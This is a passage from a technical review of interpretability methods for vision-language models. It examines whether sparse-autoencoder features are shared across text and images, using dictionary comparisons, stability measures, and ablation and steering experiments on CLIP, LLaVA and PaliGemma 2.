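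The ReLU and the extra dimensions were both necessary. In small trial runs, the ReLU alone made the model worse, and the extra dimensions alone produced neither sparsity nor better accuracy. Forcing sparsity from the start, with TopK or a penalty on total activation, also worked less well than letting it develop gradually with the ReLU.

This design largely rules out a modality split, because each feature is a separate axis of the embedding. The similarity between an image and a caption is the sum, over all features, of the image's activation times the caption's, so a feature contributes only if it is active in both. If an image and its caption had no active features in common, their similarity would be zero, the lowest possible value. Training to match images with captions therefore has to produce features that fire on both.

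The sparse model averaged 75.6% on six image classification tests, compared with 75.1% for an ordinary CLIP model trained on the same data. But it found the right caption for a COCO image 59.9% of the time, compared with 62.7% for the ordinary model. An even sparser version reached 57.0%. The researchers suggest that sparse models mostly capture the main subject of a picture, while COCO captions often mention several things.

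Sparse CLIP is an option for someone training a new model who wants it to have shared features. It doesn't help audit an existing model, because its features belong to the new model and may not resemble those of the original CLIP.

### One model, six values of ρ

Dhimoïla and colleagues trained six types of dictionary on the same embeddings from the base version of CLIP and calculated $\rho$ for each. One of them, JumpReLU, sets a score to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. They used two settings, one with 4,096 features and about 20 active per input, and another with 32,768 features and about 50 active:

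| Dictionary | Variance explained (smaller setting) | $\rho$ (smaller setting) | $\rho$ (larger setting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 69% | 0.46 | 1.71 |
| JumpReLU | 74% | 0.96 | 1.41 |
| TopK | 78% | 1.98 | 1.77 |
| BatchTopK | 78% | 0.97 | 2.71 |
| Matching pursuit | 86% | 0.33 | 1.13 |
| Matching pursuit with alignment penalty | 84% | 4.23 | 2.69 |

At the smaller setting, $\rho$ ranges from 0.33 to 4.23, so features active in both modalities are involved in between a quarter and four fifths of the similarity between images and captions. TopK and BatchTopK are similar methods and explain the same share of the variance, but $\rho$ is twice as high for TopK, which is above 1 while BatchTopK is below it. The dictionary with the best reconstruction has the lowest $\rho$. Adding the penalty lowers the explained variance by two percentage points and makes $\rho$ 13 times as high.

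At the larger setting, all six values are above 1. This is unexpected given Corollary 1, because a larger dictionary has more room for separate image and text features. It may be because each input can also use 50 features instead of 20, which makes it easier to represent a concept with a shared feature and a modality-specific remainder, as dictionary A does. Dictionary size and the number of active features changed together, so the table can't show which was responsible. Training dictionaries of both sizes with the same number of active features would separate the two effects.

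The effect of the penalty also depends on the model. Dhimoïla and colleagues write that $\rho$ increases by more than an order of magnitude across models, but their figures show this only for the base version of CLIP. For the other five dual encoders, $\rho$ increases by a factor of between 1.6 and 3.9. For SigLIP2, it goes from 0.71 to 1.48, which again crosses 1.

### Three accounts of how images and captions match

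These results bear on the earlier disagreement about how dual encoders connect images with text. Papadimitriou and colleagues emphasise linked pairs of one-modality features, while Dhimoïla and colleagues emphasise shared features and say that an ordinary SAE obscures them by learning a mixture. Lee and colleagues offer a third account, in which the same concept often has different directions in images and text, so a single shared direction is the wrong description.

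All three accounts can describe the same embeddings. In the opening example, dictionary A has a shared feature, dictionary B has two linked single-modality features, and the image and text embeddings for dogs point in different directions. Part of the disagreement is therefore about which description to prefer, and a low reconstruction error isn't enough to decide that.

Knowing whether the modality-specific parts $u$ and $v$ are the same for every concept could help in choosing between the two descriptions. Suppose a model represents 1,000 concepts. If all photographs have the same $u$ and all captions the same $v$, a dictionary like A needs only 1,002 features, while one like B needs 2,000, so the shared description is much simpler. If every concept has its own $u$ and $v$, A needs 3,000 features and B, which still needs 2,000, is simpler. A first step towards finding out which case is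 closer to the truth would be to remove the average difference between images and text and measure the distance between matched directions again, as suggested earlier.

The high values of $\rho$ under the alignment penalty are weaker evidence for shared features than they appear. The penalty rewards a feature for firing on both an image and its caption, which also increases the numerator of $\rho$, so a rise in $\rho$ shows that the training worked. The result also shows that a dictionary with many shared features can reconstruct CLIP's embeddings nearly as well as one without them, so one-modality features are avoidable, but it doesn't show that CLIP itself relies on the shared features.

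The simulations don't settle the question either. In them, an ordinary SAE can miss shared features that exist, so a split dictionary is poor evidence of a split in the model. A weak penalty also doesn't necessarily create false shared features when the directions are clearly different. But the researchers chose the true dictionary, and they note that this choice is unambiguous only at the extremes. For moderately similar directions, both dictionaries generate exactly the same data. The directions measured in CLIP, with cosines of 0.5 to 0.6 for baseball and policemen, may well fall in this range.

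Lee and colleagues simulated concepts whose text and image directions had a cosine of 0.5. A stronger alignment penalty made the image and caption codes more alike but made the recovered directions less accurate. When the two directions were identical, however, a single dictionary for both modalities did better than two separate ones. The right method therefore depends on whether the model uses the same direction for text and images, which is what the analyst is trying to find out.

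### Retraining with another seed

An analyst can at least check whether a result survives retraining. Papadimitriou and colleagues measure stability by matching the features of two dictionaries one to one and averaging the cosines between matched directions:

$$\text{stability} = \max_{P} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\left(d_i,\, d'_{P(i)}\right),$$

where $n$ is now the number of features in each dictionary, and $P$ ranges over all ways of pairing the features of one with those of the other. The averages given earlier, 0.16 for all features and 0.92 for the 512 most used ones, come from five SigLIP2 dictionaries of 4,096 features that differed only in their random seed.

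If the 512 most used features keep their average of 0.92 when all features are matched, the other 3,584 average only about 0.05, so most of them have no real counterpart in the next run. Every run could therefore produce a dictionary with, say, 300 features shared between text and images, even if most of those features differed from run to run. For a rare concept such as yaks, the analyst should train several dictionaries and report how many contain a matching feature that passes the same tests.

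Stability also varies with the type of dictionary. Dhimoïla and colleagues report the average distance between dictionaries trained from different seeds, where lower is better. At the smaller setting on CLIP, the distance was 0.07 for ReLU, 0.31 for TopK, 0.33 for BatchTopK and 0.15 for plain matching pursuit. Adding the alignment penalty to matching pursuit raised the distance from 0.15 to 0.22, although they introduced the penalty partly to guide training towards more stable solutions. ReLU was the most stable type but had the worst reconstruction, so stability alone is not a reason to trust a dictionary.

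### Which data the dictionary learns from

The mix of images and text in the training data also matters, though Papadimitriou and colleagues found that changing it mainly affected rarely used features. They judged this from two-dimensional maps of the dictionaries, not from a stability score, so it is unclear how closely the most used features matched. An analyst comparing the number of image and text features in two models should at least use the same mix for both.

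A dictionary for a multimodal language model can be trained on text tokens, image tokens or both. This choice affects the directions of the features. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, image tokens rotated the early-layer features further than text tokens did. Training on both gives images far more weight than text unless the analyst balances the token counts.

Suppose a concept's image and text directions in such a model have a cosine of 0.58. A dictionary trained only on text learns the text direction. On an image patch with the concept at the same strength, the feature's score is 58% of its score on text, which may be too low for it to fire. If it does fire, it can reconstruct at most 34% of the squared length of the image component. A dictionary trained only on images has the same problem in reverse, and a large one trained on both may learn two features.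 Depending on the dictionary, the analyst could find a text feature that barely responds to images, an image feature that barely responds to text, or a modality split for the same concept in the same model.

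## Whether the feature has the same effect on text and image inputs

A feature can fire on all the right images without affecting what the model does with them. Rajaram and colleagues averaged the activations of LLaVA-NeXT's image tokens and trained linear classifiers to recognise the object in a photograph from this average. Throughout the language model, the classifiers performed about as well as classifiers built on dedicated image networks. But zeroing the image tokens after layer 12 hardly affected the coherence of the model's descriptions. The image tokens in late layers contain information about the object, but the model seems to make little use of it there. A dog feature in one of these layers could therefore pass every test described so far, even though removing it might not change the model's descriptions.

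To find out whether the model uses a feature the same way for text and images, the analyst has to ablate or steer it on both and measure the effect on the output.

### Removing one feature from matched questions

The analyst starts with pairs of questions about the same fact. The text question might be "Rex barks and fetches sticks. What kind of animal is Rex?", while the image question shows a photograph of a dog and asks what kind of animal it is. For each question, the analyst records the logit of "dog", the score the model gives this answer before converting scores to probabilities. They then ablate the dog feature and record the logit again. As a control, they repeat the procedure with random features of equal strength.

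Let $\Delta$ be the average fall in the right answer's logit after removing the dog feature, and $\Delta^{\text{rand}}$ the average fall after removing a random one. The share of the effect that transfers from text to images is

$$T = \frac{\Delta_{\text{img}} - \Delta_{\text{img}}^{\text{rand}}}{\Delta_{\text{txt}} - \Delta_{\text{txt}}^{\text{rand}}}.$$

In an invented case, the results are:

| Fall in the logit of "dog" | Text questions | Image questions |
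|---|---|---|
| Dog feature removed | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Random feature removed | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Difference | 1.9 | 0.1 |

The transfer is 0.1 / 1.9, or about 5%. Without the control it would look like 10%, because removing any feature of this strength would cause half of the fall on images.

The estimate for images is also uncertain. If the difference has a standard deviation of 1.0 across 100 image questions, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.3. Even if the text effect were known exactly, the transfer could be anywhere between −5% and 16%. The analyst can rule out a transfer of 50% but can't distinguish 5% from zero.

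Logits are better than probabilities for this comparison because one kind of question may be easier than the other. If the logit of "dog" falls by 2.0 and the other answers' logits stay the same, a probability of 0.50 falls to 0.12, but a probability of 0.99 falls only to 0.93. An intervention can also lower every answer's logit by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The analyst can correct for this by subtracting the logit of a fixed wrong answer, such as "cat", from the logit of "dog".

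Neither the text question nor the photograph should contain the word "dog", because the model could then copy the answer without using the dog feature.

### Choosing the controls

Most features are inactive on any given input, and removing an inactive feature does nothing. A control that picks features entirely at random will therefore make almost any active feature look important. The random features should be about as active on the same inputs as the feature under test.

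*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* reports that removing selected spatial features from PaliGemma 2 one at a time lowered accuracy on questions about spatial relations by an average of 12.3 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points for random features from the same layers.

The same study shows why unrelated questions are a necessary control too. Removing features selected only because they fired more often on spatial questions lowered spatial accuracy by 15.1 points, more than the main method did. But it also lowered accuracy on general questions about images by 25.9 points, compared with 0.1 for the main method. Those features seem to matter for nearly everything the model does. In a transfer test, such a feature could easily have the same large effect on text and images, and so show transfer near 100%, without representing any particular concept.

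The method of removing the feature also matters. Replacing the model's activations with an SAE reconstruction that omits the feature adds the SAE's reconstruction error to the effect of the ablation, and this error may do more harm in one modality than in the other. When Rajaram and colleagues used reconstructions only at the image tokens, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on three question-answering tests fell slightly, but it fell almost to chance when they used them at every token. They attribute this drop to the difference between the captions used to train the SAE and the multiple-choice questions in the tests.

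It is safer to subtract only the feature's own contribution, $z_i d_i$, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* instead removes everything that lies along the feature's direction:

$$a \leftarrow a - (a \cdot d_i)\,d_i.$$

The second method prevents other features from supplying the same direction, but it removes more than the feature's own contribution. Suppose the dog feature has an activation of 2, a wolf feature has an activation of 5, and their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3. The method removes 2 + 5 × 0.3 = 3.5 along the dog direction, including 1.5 that came from the wolf feature. It also changes inputs on which the dog feature is inactive, so any average difference between images and text along this direction would affect the result.

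### Allowing for how active the feature is

A transfer of 5% could mean either that the feature is barely active on photographs or that it is active but has little effect on the model's output.

Suppose the dog feature has an activation of 4.0 on one word of the text question and 0.5 on one patch of the photograph. Its effect per unit of activation is 1.9 / 4.0 = 0.48 on text and 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.20 on images, so 42% of the per-unit effect transfers. In this case, the direction works fairly well on images, and the main problem is that photographs hardly activate the feature. If the feature instead has an activation of 0.5 on each of ten patches, its total activation on the photograph is 5.0, so its effect per unit is 0.1 / 5.0 = 0.02 and 4% transfers.

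The raw effect of ablating the feature is more useful to someone who plans to suppress a concept this way, since it measures what the ablation would achieve on real inputs. The effect per unit of activation is better for deciding whether the model uses the direction in the same way for text and images. Reporting both, along with the activations, lets readers use whichever measure suits their purpose.

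Steering lets the analyst add the same amount of a feature's direction in both modalities, but adding it to all 576 patches of an image is a much larger intervention than adding it to one word. The analyst can account for this by comparing the feature with a direction that is known to work in each modality. Suppose that adding the dog feature's direction raises the logit of "dog" by 3.0 on text and 0.6 on images. Suppose also that a direction computed from text examples raises it by 3.0 on text, and one computed from photographs raises it by 4.0 on images. The dog feature is then as effective as the text direction on text, but only 15% as effective as the image direction on images.

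### Ablation and steering answer different questions

Ablation tests whether the model depends on a feature, but it can miss a feature that the model uses if another one provides the same information. For example, a photograph might activate two dog features, either of which is enough for the model to answer "dog". Removing only one would not change the answer, so an analyst who tested each separately would conclude that the model uses neither.

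Steering tests whether adding a feature's direction is enough to change the model's output. It can work even on a type of input that never activates the feature. For example, adding a text feature for dogs to the image tokens might make the model mention dogs, even if no photograph activates that feature.

Removing a feature and steering with it can give conflicting results. For one PaliGemma 2 feature linked to text in natural scenes, *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* reports that removal lowered accuracy on such text by at least 16.5 percentage points. A steering method that included the feature's direction raised accuracy by only 0.5 points, slightly less than the 0.6 points gained by a standard method without it. The comparison is imperfect because the steering experiment used multiple-choice questions and a different version of the model. Still, adding more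 of a feature that the model needs for a task may not improve its performance.

### Directions from text and from images in LLaVA-NeXT

Rajaram and colleagues used steering to test whether directions found in text also work on image tokens. They first computed a direction from images for each of 50 random pairs of ImageNet classes, by averaging the image-token activations over photographs of each class and subtracting one average from the other. They then added that direction to every image token while the model answered questions about a photograph of the first class.

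GPT-4o mini rated how far each answer had moved towards the second class and how coherent it was. Both ratings are necessary because steering strongly enough in any direction can make the answer incoherent. The directions worked, particularly in the earlier layers. When the researchers showed the model a picture of hay bales on a farm and steered it towards "pizza", it described a picnic, keeping the outdoor setting but changing the subject.

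They computed the text directions in two ways. One was the difference between the vectors the model uses to score the two class names as possible next words. For the other, they ran the class names through the language model as text and took the difference between the two names' activations at the layer of interest. Neither kind of direction did better than random vectors at the image tokens.

These results don't establish whether a single SAE feature has the same effect on text and images, because each of these steering vectors combined many features. Rajaram and colleagues found that about 20 SAE features were enough to reproduce most of the effect of an image-derived vector. A text-derived vector could likewise combine some features that work on images with others that don't.

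The result also depends on the layer. Suppose an image-derived direction has a steering score of 0.60 at layer 8 and 0.08 at layer 24, while a random one scores 0.05 at both. If a text-derived direction scores 0.06 at layer 8, it has clearly failed, because the image-derived direction scores ten times as high. The same score at layer 24 would be weak evidence of failure, since even the image-derived direction hardly works there. Rajaram and colleagues explain their result in a similar way, saying that text features become more common at the image tokens in later layers, when the model no longer uses those tokens much for its descriptions.

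Adding the text-derived directions to written questions would be a further check. If the directions failed there too, the problem would lie in how the researchers computed them rather than in the switch from text to images.

Rajaram and colleagues also give one example with a single SAE feature. When they activated a water-related feature on all the image tokens of a picture of a cannon on dry land, the model described a moat filled with water. The feature affects how the model describes images, but the example doesn't test its effect on a written question.

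### Features in CLIP's image network that change LLaVA's answers

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) steered LLaVA 1.5 by changing the image vectors passed to its language model. They trained an SAE on patch vectors from a late layer of LLaVA's CLIP image network, then set one feature to a fixed value on every patch and passed the altered vectors on to the language model. They did not change the language model's weights or text input.

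In one example, LLaVA received a plain white image and a request for a short love poem. As the value of a pencil feature rose, the poem first took on attributes of pencils and then became a poem about pencils. Negative values had the opposite effect. With a low enough value for a knife feature, LLaVA stopped mentioning the knives in a picture of a chopping board but still described the strawberries. This intervention goes beyond ablation, which sets a feature to zero. The result shows that the feature can suppress knives in the description, but not that LLaVA normally depends on the feature to recognise them.

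For a larger test, they asked LLaVA to name what was in the image in one word, with and without setting a feature to 100. They then used CLIP to measure the similarity between the word and the 16 images that most activated the feature:

| Input images | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| White image, 1,000 features | 0.212 | 0.259 |
| 1,000 ImageNet photographs, 10 features | 0.211 | 0.263 |

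For comparison, ImageNet photographs had an average similarity of 0.283 to their own class names and 0.185 to random ones. Steering therefore covered about half of the gap between these two averages.

Using a white image may inflate this result. If LLaVA usually answers with a word such as "white", almost any object name would be closer to a feature's images. Comparing each steered answer with the images for a different feature would show how much of the gain is specific to the steered feature. The ImageNet photographs are less open to this problem because they already contain objects.

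The experiment shows that one image feature can change which words a model produces, but not that the feature responds to text input. CLIP's image network never receives the written question, so a feature there cannot fire on it. The transfer test needs an SAE inside the language model, where text and images pass through the same layers. The steering experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet used such an SAE, but only with written prompts.

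### Features for declining a question

Some features may have the same effect on text and images because they represent a decision rather than something in the input. Hasanov and colleagues looked for features that influence whether a model declines to answer a question because it lacks information.

For LLaVA 1.6, they selected these features by comparing activations on unanswerable questions about images that the model correctly declined with activations on answerable ones that it got right. They then added the directions of three features linked to declining and subtracted those of three linked to answering, at both the image and text tokens of the prompt. The steering strength depended on how active the declining features already were. On the UNK-VQA test, steering raised the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined from 33.2% to 50.3%, but lowered the share of answerable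 questions that it answered correctly from 37.5% to 31.5%.

The main text-only experiment used another model, Qwen3.5-2B, and new features selected from written maths problems. Averaged over three maths tests, the share of unanswerable problems that the model declined to answer rose from 71.0% to 88.2%, while accuracy on answerable ones fell from 71.3% to 69.2%. The method therefore works in both settings, but this doesn't show that features selected on image questions also work on text, because the model and the features changed along with the kind of input.

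Qwen3.5-2B can also process images, so it would suit a test of whether a feature's effect transfers from text to images. The analyst would select features using written problems, fix the layer and steering strength, and apply the same intervention to questions about images. Hasanov and colleagues evaluated this model on image tests, but they chose the steering settings separately for each test.

A feature found on text might fail on images for reasons unrelated to modality, because questions can be unanswerable in different ways. In LLaVA, steering helped most when the question didn't fit the image or the answer options didn't fit the question, and was less competitive when only the correct option was missing. In Qwen3.5-2B, the features from maths problems did not help even on another text task, MuSiQue, which requires combining several pieces of written evidence. The two questions in a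 transfer test should therefore be about the same fact.

A success would also be limited evidence, because Hasanov and colleagues selected the features at the last token of the prompt, where the model has already combined the image with the text. A feature that works on both text and image inputs at that token could reflect a common way of declining questions, even if the model represents the contents of text and images quite differently. It is also unclear whether the SAE matters much in this case, since steering with the model's ordinary activations did almost as well on UNK-VQA. Steering with SAE features raised the harmonic mean of the two accuracies from 35.2% to 38.7%, and steering with ordinary activations raised it to 38.2%.

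### Removing unsafe features

An important question for AI safety is whether removing a feature prevents the same dangerous behaviour in response to text and to images. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* addresses part of this question by testing PaliGemma 2 on requests that are harmful only in combination with an image. For each of six categories, such as self-harm and violence, the researchers removed the feature that seemed most closely linked to unsafe answers. The share of requests that got an unsafe answer fell by 18 to 28 percentage points, while accuracy on general questions about images changed by less than one point.

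They removed each direction only at the text tokens, but every request still came with an image, and text tokens can contain information from the image. The experiment therefore doesn't test the effect on text inputs. That would require removing the same directions while the model processes requests that are harmful from the text alone.

The researchers also note that removing some candidate features made the model's output collapse instead of making the model refuse, so they had to filter these features out. Without this filter, a feature whose removal breaks the model could appear to improve safety on both text and image inputs.

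### Removing all one-modality features from dual encoders

If an SAE is applied to the final embeddings of a dual encoder, no later layers can change a feature's effect. Removing the feature changes the similarity between an image and a text by an amount that depends only on the feature's activation, its direction and the other embedding. But this change doesn't always affect which caption the model ranks first.

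*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* tests this with retrieval. The researchers reconstructed image and caption embeddings from the SAE, removed all one-modality features, and measured the loss of recall. Recall here is the share of images and captions whose correct partner ranks first among 256 candidates. They compared plain matching-pursuit dictionaries with ones trained to align image and caption codes:

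| Model | Loss of recall, plain dictionary | Loss of recall, aligned dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, base | 0.224 | 0.125 |
| CLIP, large | 0.039 | 0.021 |
| OpenCLIP, base | 0.037 | 0.018 |
| OpenCLIP, large | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| SigLIP | 0.023 | 0.006 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.007 | −0.006 |

In the base version of CLIP, removing these features from the plain dictionary lowered recall by 22 percentage points, so some of them must help match images with captions. The drop was much smaller in the other models and close to zero for SigLIP2.

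The result for SigLIP2 is surprising at first, because in its plain dictionary, pairs of one-modality features contributed more to the similarity between images and captions than all other pairs did ($\rho = 0.71$). The explanation may be that one-modality features add about the same amount to the similarity between an image and any caption, right or wrong. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.50 to its own caption and 0.40 to a wrong one, and one-modality features supply 0.30 of each. Removing them lowers the similarities to 0.20 and 0.10, but the right caption still ranks first.

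These results show that the remaining features together are enough for retrieval in most of the models, but not that any one of them has the same effect on images and text. The lawn-and-dog feature, for example, would stay in the dictionary and could help retrieval.

The loss also depends on how the dictionary divides up the embeddings. In the invented example, removing the one-modality features from dictionary A leaves the dog direction in both the photograph and the caption, so they still match, but removing them from dictionary B leaves nothing. With real dictionaries for the base version of CLIP, at about 20 active features per input, the loss was 0.05 for TopK, 0.13 for ReLU and 0.22 for plain matching pursuit.

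Dhimoïla and colleagues also used text to edit image embeddings. They added the embedding of a phrase such as "is not red but blue" to that of a photograph, then searched for an image that matched the result. When they kept only the phrase's features that were active in both modalities, the edited embeddings were closer to those of real images, and retrieval was no worse. Unlike the text-derived directions in LLaVA-NeXT, these text features were usable on images. One likely reason is that CLIP is trained to make text and image embeddings directly comparable, whereas a language model's text and image tokens don't have to be. However, the edit again used many features at once.

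### Choosing a feature from captions and steering images

The concept steering experiment by Lee and colleagues comes closer to testing individual features. For each of 80 kinds of object in COCO, they found the text feature whose average activation differed most between captions that mentioned the object and captions that didn't. They then took the matching feature from their separate image dictionary and added its direction to the embeddings of 100 images without the object. If the steering worked, the images nearest to the altered embedding should contain the object.

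Their method retrieved such images more successfully than single dictionaries trained with an alignment penalty or the group-sparse loss. This is causal evidence that matching features by co-activation can connect a concept in captions with the same concept in images. However, the experiment uses two linked features with different directions. The text feature only determines which image feature to use, and its own direction is never applied to an image.

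Adding the text feature's direction to the images would be an informative comparison. The two baseball features' directions have a cosine of 0.58, so adding one unit of the text direction moves an image embedding by 0.58 along the image direction and by 0.81 perpendicular to it. If the perpendicular movement did no harm, the text direction would be a little over half as effective as the image direction. If the text direction did no better than a random one, matching the two features would be useful only for finding the right image feature.

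The single dictionaries are closer to a transfer test, because the feature selected on captions is presumably the same one that the researchers added to images. But the experiment measures the effect of steering only on images, so it can't show whether the feature would have the same effect on captions.

### What the experiments hold fixed

The experiments differ in whether they follow the same feature from one modality to the other:

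| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Same feature on text and images? |
|---|---|---|
| Text and image directions in LLaVA-NeXT | Steering vectors, at image tokens | No, and they tested only images |
| Features in CLIP's image network | One feature | No, it exists only for images |
| Declining questions | Sets of six features | No, they selected separate features in different models |
| Unsafe features in PaliGemma 2 | One feature, at text tokens | No, every request included an image |
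| Retrieval with dual encoders | All one-modality features | No, they removed a whole group |
| Concept steering with separate dictionaries | One image feature, chosen through a text feature | No, they used two linked features |
| Concept steering with a single dictionary | One feature | Partly: they selected it on text and steered only images |

None of these experiments measures the effect of one fixed feature on both text and image questions. The spatial features in PaliGemma 2 would be a good starting point because their effect on image questions is already known. An analyst could replace each picture with a written description of the scene, ask the same question, and remove the same direction. The model would first have to answer the written questions about as well as the visual ones, because removing the direction can't lower accuracy if the model is already guessing.
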